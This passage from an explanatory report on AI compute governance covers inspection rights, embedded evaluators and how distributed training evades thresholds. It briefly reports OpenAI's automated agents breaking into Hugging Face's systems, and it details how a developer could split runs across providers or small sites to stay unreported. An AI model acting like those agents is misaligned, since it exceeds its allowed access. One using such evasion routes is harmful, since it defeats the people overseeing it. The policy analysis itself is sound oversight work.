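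The states would also care what else the key could do. Ansari thinks chip-importing countries will resist any system that lets a foreign power disable their machines. They might accept a chip that can only respond to queries, particularly if it reveals just its general location or whether it passed an agreed test. Some proposals would require approval from a majority of governments before anyone could use stronger powers, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

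## Inspection and audit by consent

Several of the hardware methods still need a person at the site to check that nobody has opened an enclosure or run an undeclared cable out of the building. To send someone, an overseer that doesn't govern the site usually needs the operator's permission to enter and the host state's permission for a foreign official to work on its territory. A private auditor often needs only the operator's permission.

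Operators and states normally agree to visits in advance, through a treaty, contract or licence. They agree because they want something in return, such as chips, customers or the right to inspect a rival.

### The parts of an inspection right

Suppose an American overseer negotiates a right to inspect a cluster in Sydney. The agreement would have to settle six points:

1. The scope says which rooms, machines and records the inspectors may see. If it covers only the declared cluster, they can't enter the hall next door.
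2. The notice period says how much warning the operator gets.
3. The agreement names who may inspect: the overseer's own officials, an international body or a private firm. The operator or host state may want to reject individuals.
4. It says what the inspectors may copy or take away, such as usage logs, photographs or a sample chip.
5. It protects secrets. Inspectors might read sensitive files only on the operator's computers, for instance, or report only whether the cluster passed.
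6. It says what happens if the operator refuses entry.

The right notice period depends on what the inspectors are looking for. Inspectors who only want to count chips can give 24 hours' notice, because a rack of 72 Blackwell chips weighs more than a tonne and an operator could hardly clear out a large cluster in a day. But an operator can stop a training run and delete its files in minutes. To catch a run in progress, inspectors need either a surprise visit or records that the operator can't alter before the inspection.

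### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, has the most experience of inspecting sites it does not govern. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons must sign agreements that let IAEA inspectors check their nuclear material. The work goes roughly as follows:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and reports later changes.
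2. Inspectors compare the declaration with the facility's books, then count, weigh and sample the material.
3. They put seals on containers and install cameras, so that they don't have to measure everything again on the next visit.
4. They investigate any difference between the declaration and what they find.

The IAEA's standard agreement requires 24 hours' notice for routine inspections at the most sensitive facilities and a week's notice at others, though the agency may make some visits unannounced. The state can object to particular inspectors, but if it keeps rejecting them, the IAEA's governing board can consider the matter.

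Before 1991, inspectors regularly checked declared material at Iraq's Tuwaitha site while Iraq did secret weapons work in other buildings there. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, which states can choose to accept. It gives inspectors access to more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building on a site they are already visiting. The state can protect commercial secrets through "managed access", for example by covering equipment or turning off screens.

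The IAEA sets the frequency of its checks partly by how quickly a state could turn the material into a bomb. For separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, it aims to detect a diversion within about a month. An overseer of compute could use the same reasoning. If the 36,000 chips planned for Aolani's cluster in Malaysia were B200s running at 40 percent utilisation, they would perform:

36,000 × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × 0.40 ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

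At that speed, the cluster would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in less than four days and 10²⁶ in about 36 days. Inspectors who came once a month would probably miss the smaller run altogether, so they would depend on records from meters, cameras and logs since their last visit.

#### When states refused

North Korea's case shows that a refused inspection can be a clear warning but doesn't reveal how much a country is producing. In 1992 the IAEA's samples suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the treaty. A deal with the United States in 1994 kept inspectors at its Yongbyon nuclear complex for several years. In December 2002 North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors, so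 the IAEA could no longer measure what it was producing. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

Iran removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras in June 2022. The IAEA later said it had lost track of Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and could not reconstruct what had happened in the missing period. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Inspectors could then no longer check Iran's stock of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent.

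A gap in the records could be worse for compute than for nuclear material. Inspectors who return to a nuclear site can at least weigh the uranium that is still there. A finished training run may leave only a file, which the developer can copy to another country, and the chips look the same as they did before the run.

### Audit rights in bank outsourcing

European banks run much of their work on rented cloud computers, so a failure at one provider could disrupt many banks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, addresses this risk. It gives banks and their regulators rights over some of the companies that also rent out AI compute.

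If a provider's service supports an important function at a bank, the contract must give the bank, an auditor it appoints and its regulator the right to access, inspect and audit the provider. They can copy relevant documents on site if these are critical to the provider's operations, and the provider has to cooperate. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on another way to get the same assurance.

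A large cloud company couldn't easily host a separate audit team from every bank it serves. Banks may therefore organise a pooled audit, in which several of them appoint one team and share the results. Overseers from several countries could do the same at a large AI data centre. The operator would then have to admit fewer people, but any mistake the team made would affect all the overseers.

Banks want these audits because they suffer if the provider fails. A company secretly training a model has no such reason to want its provider audited. A compute overseer would therefore need a right to audit the provider without waiting for the customer to act.

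DORA also lets the EU's financial authorities directly oversee providers that they designate as critical. They named the first 19 in November 2025, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. One authority leads the oversight of each provider and can demand information, inspect premises and impose daily fines for failing to cooperate. It can inspect a site outside the EU only if it meets four conditions:

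- The inspection is necessary for its duties.
- The site is directly connected with services to financial companies in the EU.
- The provider consents.
- The host country's authority has received official notice and has not objected.

If the inspection can't go ahead, the EU authority decides using the facts and documents it has. DORA also bars financial companies in the EU from using a critical provider from outside the EU unless the provider sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being designated critical. As a last resort, national regulators can make banks stop using a provider that has not dealt with the risks. A provider that refuses entry to a data centre in Virginia therefore still risks losing financial customers in the EU.

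### American end-use checks

BIS, the US export-control agency, sends officers abroad to carry out end-use checks, which look at whether buyers are using controlled goods as they promised. An officer may visit before BIS grants a licence, to see whether the buyer is genuine, or after delivery, to see whether the goods are still there. BIS completed about 1,500 of these checks in the 2023 fiscal year, a record.

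The checks reach only a small share of exports. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found in 2004 that BIS had checked 428 of 7,680 licensed exports to countries of concern over three years, or about 6 percent. It also found that the officers often didn't check whether buyers were following the licence conditions, and that some lacked the technical training to do so. An officer who can count servers may still be unable to tell who is using them remotely.

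The host state can block a check by doing nothing. Under a 2004 understanding, China's commerce ministry arranges these checks in China and accompanies the American officers. By October 2022, the ministry had not allowed one for more than two years. BIS then announced that if a government prevented a check for 60 days, it would begin adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes it harder to buy American goods. After another 60 days, BIS would begin adding the company to the Entity List, the export blacklist.

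BIS put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List the same day. Checks soon resumed, and in December BIS removed 25 Chinese organisations that had passed them. It also moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia had prevented checks. The threat seems to have worked in China, where many companies wanted American technology, but Russia was already under heavy sanctions and had less to lose.

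### Data centres approved in advance

BIS adapted this approach to AI compute in October 2024. Since 2007 its validated end-user programme had let approved buyers in China, and later India, receive certain goods without a separate licence for each shipment. The new rule (Federal Register, 2024) made a similar authorisation available to data centres in any country to which exports of advanced AI chips required a licence, except countries under an American arms embargo.

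An application required consent from both the operator and its government. The operator had to agree to on-site reviews by American officials and submit a list of current and potential customers, unless the law prevented it. It also had to describe its physical security, its cybersecurity and how much compute each intended use would need. Its government would normally have to assure the United States that it would keep the technology secure.

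An approved operator had to report to BIS every six months. As summarised in the Federal Register, the reports would include:

- an inventory of the chips it had received, with dates
- a description of how it was using its compute
- a list of its customers and what each was doing with the capacity

BIS could also require an operator to cap certain customers' computing power, and could suspend or revoke the approval at any time. The review clause set no notice period.

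Of the American rules, this rule came closest to a full inspection right over foreign compute. It combined customer records, usage reports and visits, and the operator had a strong reason to cooperate because it wanted more chips. Its weakness was that the operator wrote the usage reports, and a visiting official could do little to check them when the customer was leasing bare-metal servers.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 replaced the scheme with more elaborate approvals, which BIS stopped enforcing in May along with the rest of that rule. The scheme's legal status has been unclear since then, and the American rule of November 2026 relies mainly on licences. BIS has also shown that it will cancel older approvals. In August 2025 it announced that it would withdraw validated status from the Chinese factories of the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix.

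### G42 and the Emirates

G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology company whose chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. American officials worried about its links with Chinese companies such as Huawei. In April 2024 Microsoft announced it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and work with it to provide cloud services. The companies also gave security assurances in an agreement they had negotiated with both governments.

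The governments have not published the full agreement. According to company statements and press reports, G42 promised to follow American trade and security rules, remove Chinese equipment and control who used the technology. Reuters reported that Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises. This makes Microsoft partly an overseer, although it is also G42's investor and business partner and would lose money if the relationship ended.

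In May 2025 the two governments announced a much larger partnership, including an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. American companies would operate much of it, and the Emirates promised to align its security rules with America's. That November, the Commerce Department authorised the sale to G42 of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting conditions. It did not publish the conditions, so outsiders can't tell whether American officials may enter the buildings, how much notice they must give or whether G42 must hand over usage records.

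The American rule of November 2026 may extend this arrangement if G42 qualifies for the preapproved-entity exception that Holland & Knight describes. The preapproval conditions would then probably matter more than the rule's general text.

The Emirates arrangement also lacks a check that DORA has. G42's chairman holds a senior post in the host government, so the operator and the host state are unlikely to act independently. If G42 wanted to keep inspectors out, the Emirates would be unlikely to press it to let them in.

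### Proposals for inspecting data centres under a treaty

Two studies of possible international agreements on AI describe what inspectors could do at a data centre. The simplest method in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is for inspectors to visit each declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody removes any. States could begin immediately if they agreed to the visits, and the study argues that such access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

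The visits would have to begin early in a chip's life. Inspectors can make sure that a declared chip stays where it is, but they can't count one that someone smuggled away before anyone declared it. The study therefore recommends following chips from the factory, which it describes as easier than searching the world for secret data centres because only a few companies make the chips.

Inspectors could also limit what a cluster can do. In one proposal, groups of 128 chips would have fast connections within each group but very slow ones to anything outside it. The slow connections could carry the text of a chatbot's answers, but not the far larger updates that chips exchange during a big training run. Inspectors would check the cables and network equipment without reading any code. According to the study, engineers could probably build this with minor changes to existing technology.

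Baker and colleagues say inspectors have to check both that declared work follows the rules and that nobody is using large amounts of compute without declaring it. They propose six layers of evidence. Three are technical: security features in the chip, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure power use or similar signals. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and each state's own intelligence agencies.

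The layers that depend on people could begin with little preparation, while determined states could probably get around the technical ones until researchers solve several problems. A large training run needs many skilled workers, any of whom might talk. But whistleblowing may help least with secret government projects, where an overseer needs it most, because workers could face prison for speaking to a foreign inspector. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that how well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know and how loyal they are.

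### Evaluators inside AI companies

An overseer can also send people to the developer instead of the data centre. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to admit outside evaluators and give them access similar to that of employees. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised the same. Two months earlier, OpenAI's automated agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, had helped investigate, but the three outside investigators had only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

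#### Anthropic

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun to give METR employee-level access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material.

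METR's first report under such terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR wrote that it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Readers learned what METR thought and what kinds of evidence were missing, but had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

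Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. Anthropic is also paying Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group, to carry out evaluations. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

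#### OpenAI

OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo and Transluce test whether AI models behave deceptively or otherwise against their developers' wishes, and Goodfire studies what happens inside the models. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

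Critics objected that this was far less than Altman had promised. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo may talk freely only with staff the company approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others and that the industry does not yet have settled standards for this work.

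Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so, according to the commentator thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That right matters because it lets outsiders learn of a refusal.

#### Whether the pledges cover compute records

Anthropic's pledge may cover compute records. Its list of excluded material doesn't mention them, and METR's staff have broad access and can perhaps read them. But *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) gives compute and training details as examples of information too commercially sensitive to publish. A government relying on METR would probably receive a conclusion about Anthropic's compute use without the figures behind it.

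OpenAI's pledge seems narrower. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's description of what evaluators may see, which includes model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, but not records of how OpenAI divides its compute among projects. METR's main task is to study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, which it could do well without knowing whether OpenAI had trained another model elsewhere.

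Neither company promised to account for all its chips, and both rent capacity from other companies. An evaluator at a developer's office would need invoices and usage records from those providers to check that the developer's list of jobs was complete.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much deception it could have caught. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading developers. The table shows how the evidence on compute gets stronger at each level.

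| Level | Evidence on compute | Hidden training runs | Rough cost | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The company's statements about training | Would miss them | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable |
| AAL-2 | Compute allocation records and samples of training logs | Would probably miss them | About $1 million or more | Expected by mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Detailed compute accounts with cryptographic proof, and continuous monitoring | Should find large ones | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
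| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs, proofs from the hardware and short-notice inspections | Should find even fairly small ones | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that large investments would begin soon, and Brundage and colleagues said neither level was feasible yet. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, so they have a professional interest in more auditing, though the paper clearly describes what the cheaper audits would miss.

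An auditor at AAL-2 could see how the company says it allocated its compute, but would have to assume that the company was not actively lying. A foreign government worried about a secret training run can't assume that, so it would want at least AAL-3, where the auditor may examine any system or decision and someone other than the company pays for the work.

AAL-4 is meant to be strong enough for an agreement between the United States and China. Several teams would work independently, visit sites without warning and destroy a sample of chips to look for tampering. Whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting unaccounted-for compute. The audits would cost several million dollars a year, a few percent of the $135 million a year that Datasection's client agreed to pay for the Osaka cluster, so cost alone would probably not rule them out. Persuading a government to accept unannounced visits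 to its most valuable computers is harder.

The current arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic don't fit neatly into these levels. METR has the kind of access to Anthropic's staff and systems that an AAL-2 audit needs, and perhaps more. But an evaluator who examines only one training run or one set of tests can't support a claim about everything a company does with its chips.

### Withdrawing consent

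A company or state may admit inspectors for years while it has nothing to hide, then shut them out when it begins something forbidden. Voluntary schemes are particularly vulnerable to this. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers, and Ansari points out that the arrangement doesn't settle how anyone would check compliance if a developer stopped cooperating.

Baker and colleagues reply that an overseer can presume a violation when a party refuses access, as in nuclear non-proliferation. An agreement can also make refusal itself a violation, so the overseer doesn't first have to prove what is happening inside the building.

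How much a refusal reveals depends on how often innocent operators refuse too. Suppose 5 percent of operators are breaking the rules, 80 percent of those would refuse an inspection, and 20 percent of the innocent ones would also refuse, to protect trade secrets. The chance that an operator who refuses is guilty would be:

(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 0.17

Now suppose operators that refuse inspection lose their next shipment of chips, so only 2 percent of innocent operators still refuse. If the guilty refused as often as before, the chance that a refusing operator is guilty would rise to about 68 percent. But some of the guilty would probably let the inspectors in and try to hide the evidence. If only half of the guilty refused, the chance would be 57 percent. A penalty therefore makes a refusal stronger evidence of guilt, but it also requires inspectors who can catch the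 violators who let them in.

The precedents only partly support the reply. China allowed checks again after BIS set deadlines, because its companies had sales and supplies to protect. North Korea's refusal in 1993 was a strong signal, but other states did not impose a penalty that outweighed its wish for a bomb. A government that regards a secret AI project as vital to its security might also refuse.

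BIS's timetable is also too slow for compute, allowing 120 days between a blocked request and the start of blacklisting. In that time, the 36,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 30 times the EU threshold. An agreement on compute would need deadlines of days instead of months. It could also require cameras and meters to keep sending data during disputes over access, so that cutting them off would count as a refusal and the deadline would start running immediately.

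## Work divided among several providers

An inspector with full access to one data centre sees only the work done there. If a customer divides a job among data centres owned by different companies, each company's records can be complete and honest without showing the size of the whole job. A government can order every provider on its territory to hand over its records, but an overseer that relies on access rights must first find out which providers to ask, and then needs a separate right of access to each one, perhaps under several countries' laws.

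### Structuring

Structuring, a term from banking, means dividing something so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. American banks must report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in a day, so someone who wants to deposit $36,000 without being reported might take $9,000 to each of four banks, where each deposit would look ordinary.

In the United States, splitting cash deposits to avoid a report is a crime even if the depositor earned the money honestly. Each bank must add up a customer's cash transactions over the day and report suspicious patterns among smaller ones. All the reports go to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which can match those from different banks.

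No central office tracks customers' use of compute across providers. Ansari points out that each provider has records only of its own customers, and that a customer turned away by one provider can spread its work over several others. The classifiers used to identify training also become less accurate when a customer divides the training among providers.

A depositor can split cash with almost no effort, and a customer can split inference among several providers nearly as easily. A training run is harder to divide, but doing so has become much easier since 2023.

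### Training with infrequent synchronisation

In ordinary training, chips share their updates after every batch of data. They do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, so they need extremely fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) this way would take about 5,000 years over typical home internet connections.

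A method called DiLoCo, published in 2023, reduces how much the sites need to communicate. Each site trains its own copy of the model alone for many steps, up to 500 in some experiments. The sites then average their changes, and all continue from the result. Synchronising every 500 steps instead of after every step cuts the traffic by a factor of 500, and the sites can reduce it further by compressing what they send.

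The copies drift apart between synchronisations, which wastes some of the work. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight did as much harm as losing a third of the compute. If the trend continued to 10,000 sites, the developer would need about six times as much compute as at a single site.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes between the two kinds of training in its title. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several distant sites, as OpenAI did to train GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many parties contribute machines and no central organisation is in charge.

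Few places can supply enough electricity for the biggest training runs, which gives large companies a reason to spread them across several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a run that would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites, though Epoch expects companies to build multi-gigawatt data centres first. An overseer with access to such a company can ask it about the whole run, but if no single company controls a decentralised run, there may be nobody who can answer.

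### The record so far

The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, over the internet in 2024. Up to 14 sites took part, each with eight H100s, and they synchronised about every 38 minutes. Epoch AI estimates that the model performed about as well as a conventionally trained model from the same period that used a similar amount of compute.

The table compares it with later runs. The compute figures for Consilience and Pluralis-8B come from a standard approximation:

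training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved in advance |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | About 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved in advance |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Open to anyone |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | About 2.6 × 10²² | Open to anyone |

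*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these training runs. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, most of them probably using the required minimum of eight B200 GPUs. The machines spent 94.5 percent of their time computing and only about 70 seconds per round communicating. The finished model scored slightly higher than Meta's Llama 2 70B on a common test of general knowledge, 67.1 percent to 65.6, and slightly lower on some other tests. Llama 2 came out in 2023, so the result was respectable but far from the frontier.

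Pluralis-8B was smaller but was trained on machines that were much more ordinary. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe training it over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics cards. Although machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, the system achieved 63 percent of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs used about a thousandth of the compute of a leading model such as xAI's Grok 4. This gap changed little with Covenant-72B, which used about a twentieth of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. A single cluster of 758 H100s at 40 percent utilisation could do the same work in under three weeks.

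Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for leading models. At those rates decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, although Epoch AI doubts that the volunteers and start-ups behind them can gather enough chips this decade. Growth has recently slowed to roughly fivefold a year, judging by Covenant-72B, which used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 had about 16 months earlier. At that rate the gap would not close, though two runs are weak evidence of a trend.

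### What it would cost to disperse a large run

These projects published what they were doing. A developer trying to hide a run might spend far more, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates how much. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, released the study in May 2026.

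The paper tests the strictest proposal its author could find, a treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. In its scenario, a developer buys chips and spreads them across sites too small to require registration. The sites have ordinary 100-megabit-per-second internet connections, and the overseer is actively looking for them.

#### The efficiency model

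The model starts with the operations that the chips perform and multiplies them by an efficiency factor, η (eta):

effective compute = operations performed × η

Several losses go into η:

- Synchronising rarely loses about 2 to 10 percent.
- Compressing the updates loses about 1 percent.
- Averaging many copies that have learned from different data is usually the most expensive part. Depending on the number of copies and the size of the model, between 10 and 85 percent of the compute goes to waste.
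- If the model is too large for one site, several sites must hold parts of it and exchange intermediate results, which adds a further loss.

A second factor, χ (chi), allows for the limited memory at each site. Small sites tend to force the developer to train a small model on more data than is ideal, so the result is worse than the compute could have produced:

quality-adjusted compute = effective compute × χ

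For 34 sites, the study gives an η of 0.37 and a χ of 0.625. The chips would have to perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to get 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute, and the resulting model would be as good as one from a well-planned run of 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at a single site.

| Effective compute | Rule with this threshold | Sites | Hardware cost | Quality-adjusted compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | The proposed treaty | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
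| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI developers | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The study finds that dispersing a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about three times as much as running it at one site. That would deter a company with a cheaper legal option, but perhaps not one facing a ban. The table may overstate the cost of breaking the rules, because the EU threshold counts all operations used for training, however inefficient, so the 34 sites would pass it well before producing 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute.

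The results are less alarming at the top of the range. In the study's own figures, $3.8 billion of hardware buys the equivalent of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the estimated training compute of GPT-4, a 2023 model, although Rahman concludes that dispersed training could produce models "as capable as current frontier models". Rahman argues that the adjustment for overtraining behind this figure is too harsh, since developers often train small models for longer on purpose to make them cheaper to run. That is a fair point about modest overtraining, but this run would use 51 times the ideal amount of data for its model size.

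#### Time and extrapolation

The developer has up to 740 days. After that, someone who started later with better chips, better software and more money would overtake it. The limit comes from adding the three growth rates and taking the inverse. The study assumes that a treaty would slow annual growth to 6 percent for hardware, 50 percent for software and 3 percent for spending:

1 ÷ (ln 1.06 + ln 1.50 + ln 1.03) ≈ 2.03 years

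At today's growth rates, the limit would be only about four and a half months. A developer could still pass the thresholds in a shorter run, but it would have to use more hardware or accept a weaker model.

The model's main weakness is that its efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, while the study applies them to AI models 10 to 300 times as large with up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B did better than the model predicted in some respects, so the estimates could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures above 10²⁶ FLOP very uncertain.

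### Countermeasures

Rahman also rates what an overseer could do about it.

| Measure | Against private developers | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
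| Limit on unregistered memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

The recommended measures take advantage of the inefficiency of dispersed training. A dispersed run needs more chips than a central one, so a registry is more likely to show that some are missing. It also needs more staff to install and repair machines at many sites, which means more potential whistleblowers. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would reward people who report export violations. Rahman suggests a similar programme for secret training runs.

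Current proposals define a cluster only by its speed. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site using them can hold a large model and still fall below the threshold. Adding the memory limit would close this gap. The developer would then need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and the cost of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would rise by roughly half.

Inspectors would have to visit several suspected sites simultaneously, because newer training methods can continue after losing a few sites. None of these measures alone would stop a determined state. The study concludes that existing technical measures are inadequate, but that a registry, whistleblowers, inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together make dispersed training detectable again.

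A customer that rents compute from a few large providers doesn't have to hide any chips or run thousands of sites. With only four or five copies of the model to average, it would also lose much less efficiency than the developer in the study. But every provider has a contract, a bill and a record of the customer's use.

### Four providers and one run

Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of four unrelated providers, in Osaka, Sydney, Frankfurt and Toronto, for 120 days. At 40 percent utilisation, each provider's chips perform:

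700 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × 10,368,000 seconds ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

| | Each provider's records | All four together |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 700 | 2,800 |
| TPP | 11.1 million | 44.3 million |
| FLOP in 120 days | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.15 × 10²⁵ |
| EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 percent | 115 percent |

No provider would see anything reportable. Each is also below the American threshold of 12 million TPP. The American rule counts linked data centres as one, but it is unclear whether this applies when only the customer has linked them.

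Providers could reveal the total by attaching the same identifier to the same customer. Finance already has one, the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that companies use when they trade in many financial markets. The public register behind it can also list a company's direct and ultimate parents, so an overseer could add up rentals by different subsidiaries. For each large rental, the overseer would need:

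- the identifiers of the customer and its ultimate parent
- the number and type of chips
- the start and end dates
- the chip-hours used, and the utilisation if the provider can measure it

Providers hold most of this already for billing.

A provider also has to report rentals well below the overseer's threshold. If providers reported only customers who used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the overseer would receive no reports of this run. If they reported every customer above 10²⁴, a customer would need more than ten providers to exceed 10²⁵ without being reported. At $3 per chip-hour, 10²⁴ FLOP on H100s costs about $2 million, so the lower reporting threshold would affect few small customers.

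The reported total can be too low. If the Toronto provider didn't report, the other three providers' reports would add up to only 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the run would appear legal. A customer could also avoid having its use added together by buying through four front companies with no recorded common parent. The overseer would then have to rely on ownership and payment checks, or notice that four new customers had started and stopped on the same days.

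Honest customers can look suspicious too, since a bank that rented 700 chips from each provider for four unrelated projects would produce the same total. Regular data exchanges between the sites would be better evidence of a single run. Kryś and colleagues say overseers might detect these exchanges from traffic volumes and internet addresses, but that this would be hard unless providers shared information, and that customers could probably disguise the pattern. In July 2025 they judged that work on know-your-customer checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with the risk.

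### Legal limits on sharing records

The providers' contracts usually promise confidentiality, as Datasection's did in Osaka. A national law can override that promise for providers under its authority, but in this example the overseer would need help from Japan, Australia, Germany and Canada.

American constitutional law could limit what a provider may collect for the government. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, discusses the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. Courts may treat a provider as the government's agent if it has no reason of its own to monitor a customer's data. Recording chip-hours should therefore be legally safer than scanning the customer's files, since the provider needs chip-hours to prepare the bill.

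Providers may violate competition law if they send the records to one another. The Sydney provider could learn from them that its customer also rents in Osaka, and how much it rents there. Rivals could use this information to divide customers between them or avoid undercutting each other. Authorities in the United States and the EU can treat such exchanges as illegal coordination.

The providers could avoid most of this risk by reporting only to the overseer and leaving out prices. The overseer would add up the records and contact a provider only if it had to act, without naming the other three. American law protects banks that share information with each other about suspected money laundering. To share information directly in the same way, the providers would need similar protection from each of the four countries.

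### Peer-to-peer networks

Oversight through providers assumes that there are providers to ask, but a peer-to-peer network has none. The participants' computers coordinate directly, and anyone can join without approval. The other participants check a newcomer's work, for example with cryptographic proofs. Kryś and colleagues warn that such a network might have no point from which anyone could shut down a dangerous model. When they wrote, no training system was fully decentralised, but some developers were aiming for that.

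The open training runs of 2026 still had points where an overseer could intervene. Covenant-72B used a validator, a program that scored participants' updates and chose which to include in each round. Participants exchanged those updates through storage at Cloudflare, an American company. Avraham and colleagues describe a single "Authorizer" that admitted every machine to the Pluralis-8B run. An overseer with authority over Pluralis could have required it to record or refuse participants, and one with authority over Cloudflare could have demanded its account records.

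A later network might do without these services, and the overseer would then have to go to the participants or their chip suppliers. That is manageable when each participant needs eight B200s, which are expensive and subject to export controls, but it would be very hard if participants used gaming computers at home. Each machine in the Pluralis-8B run also held only one part of the model, so an inspector who seized one machine would not have had the whole model.

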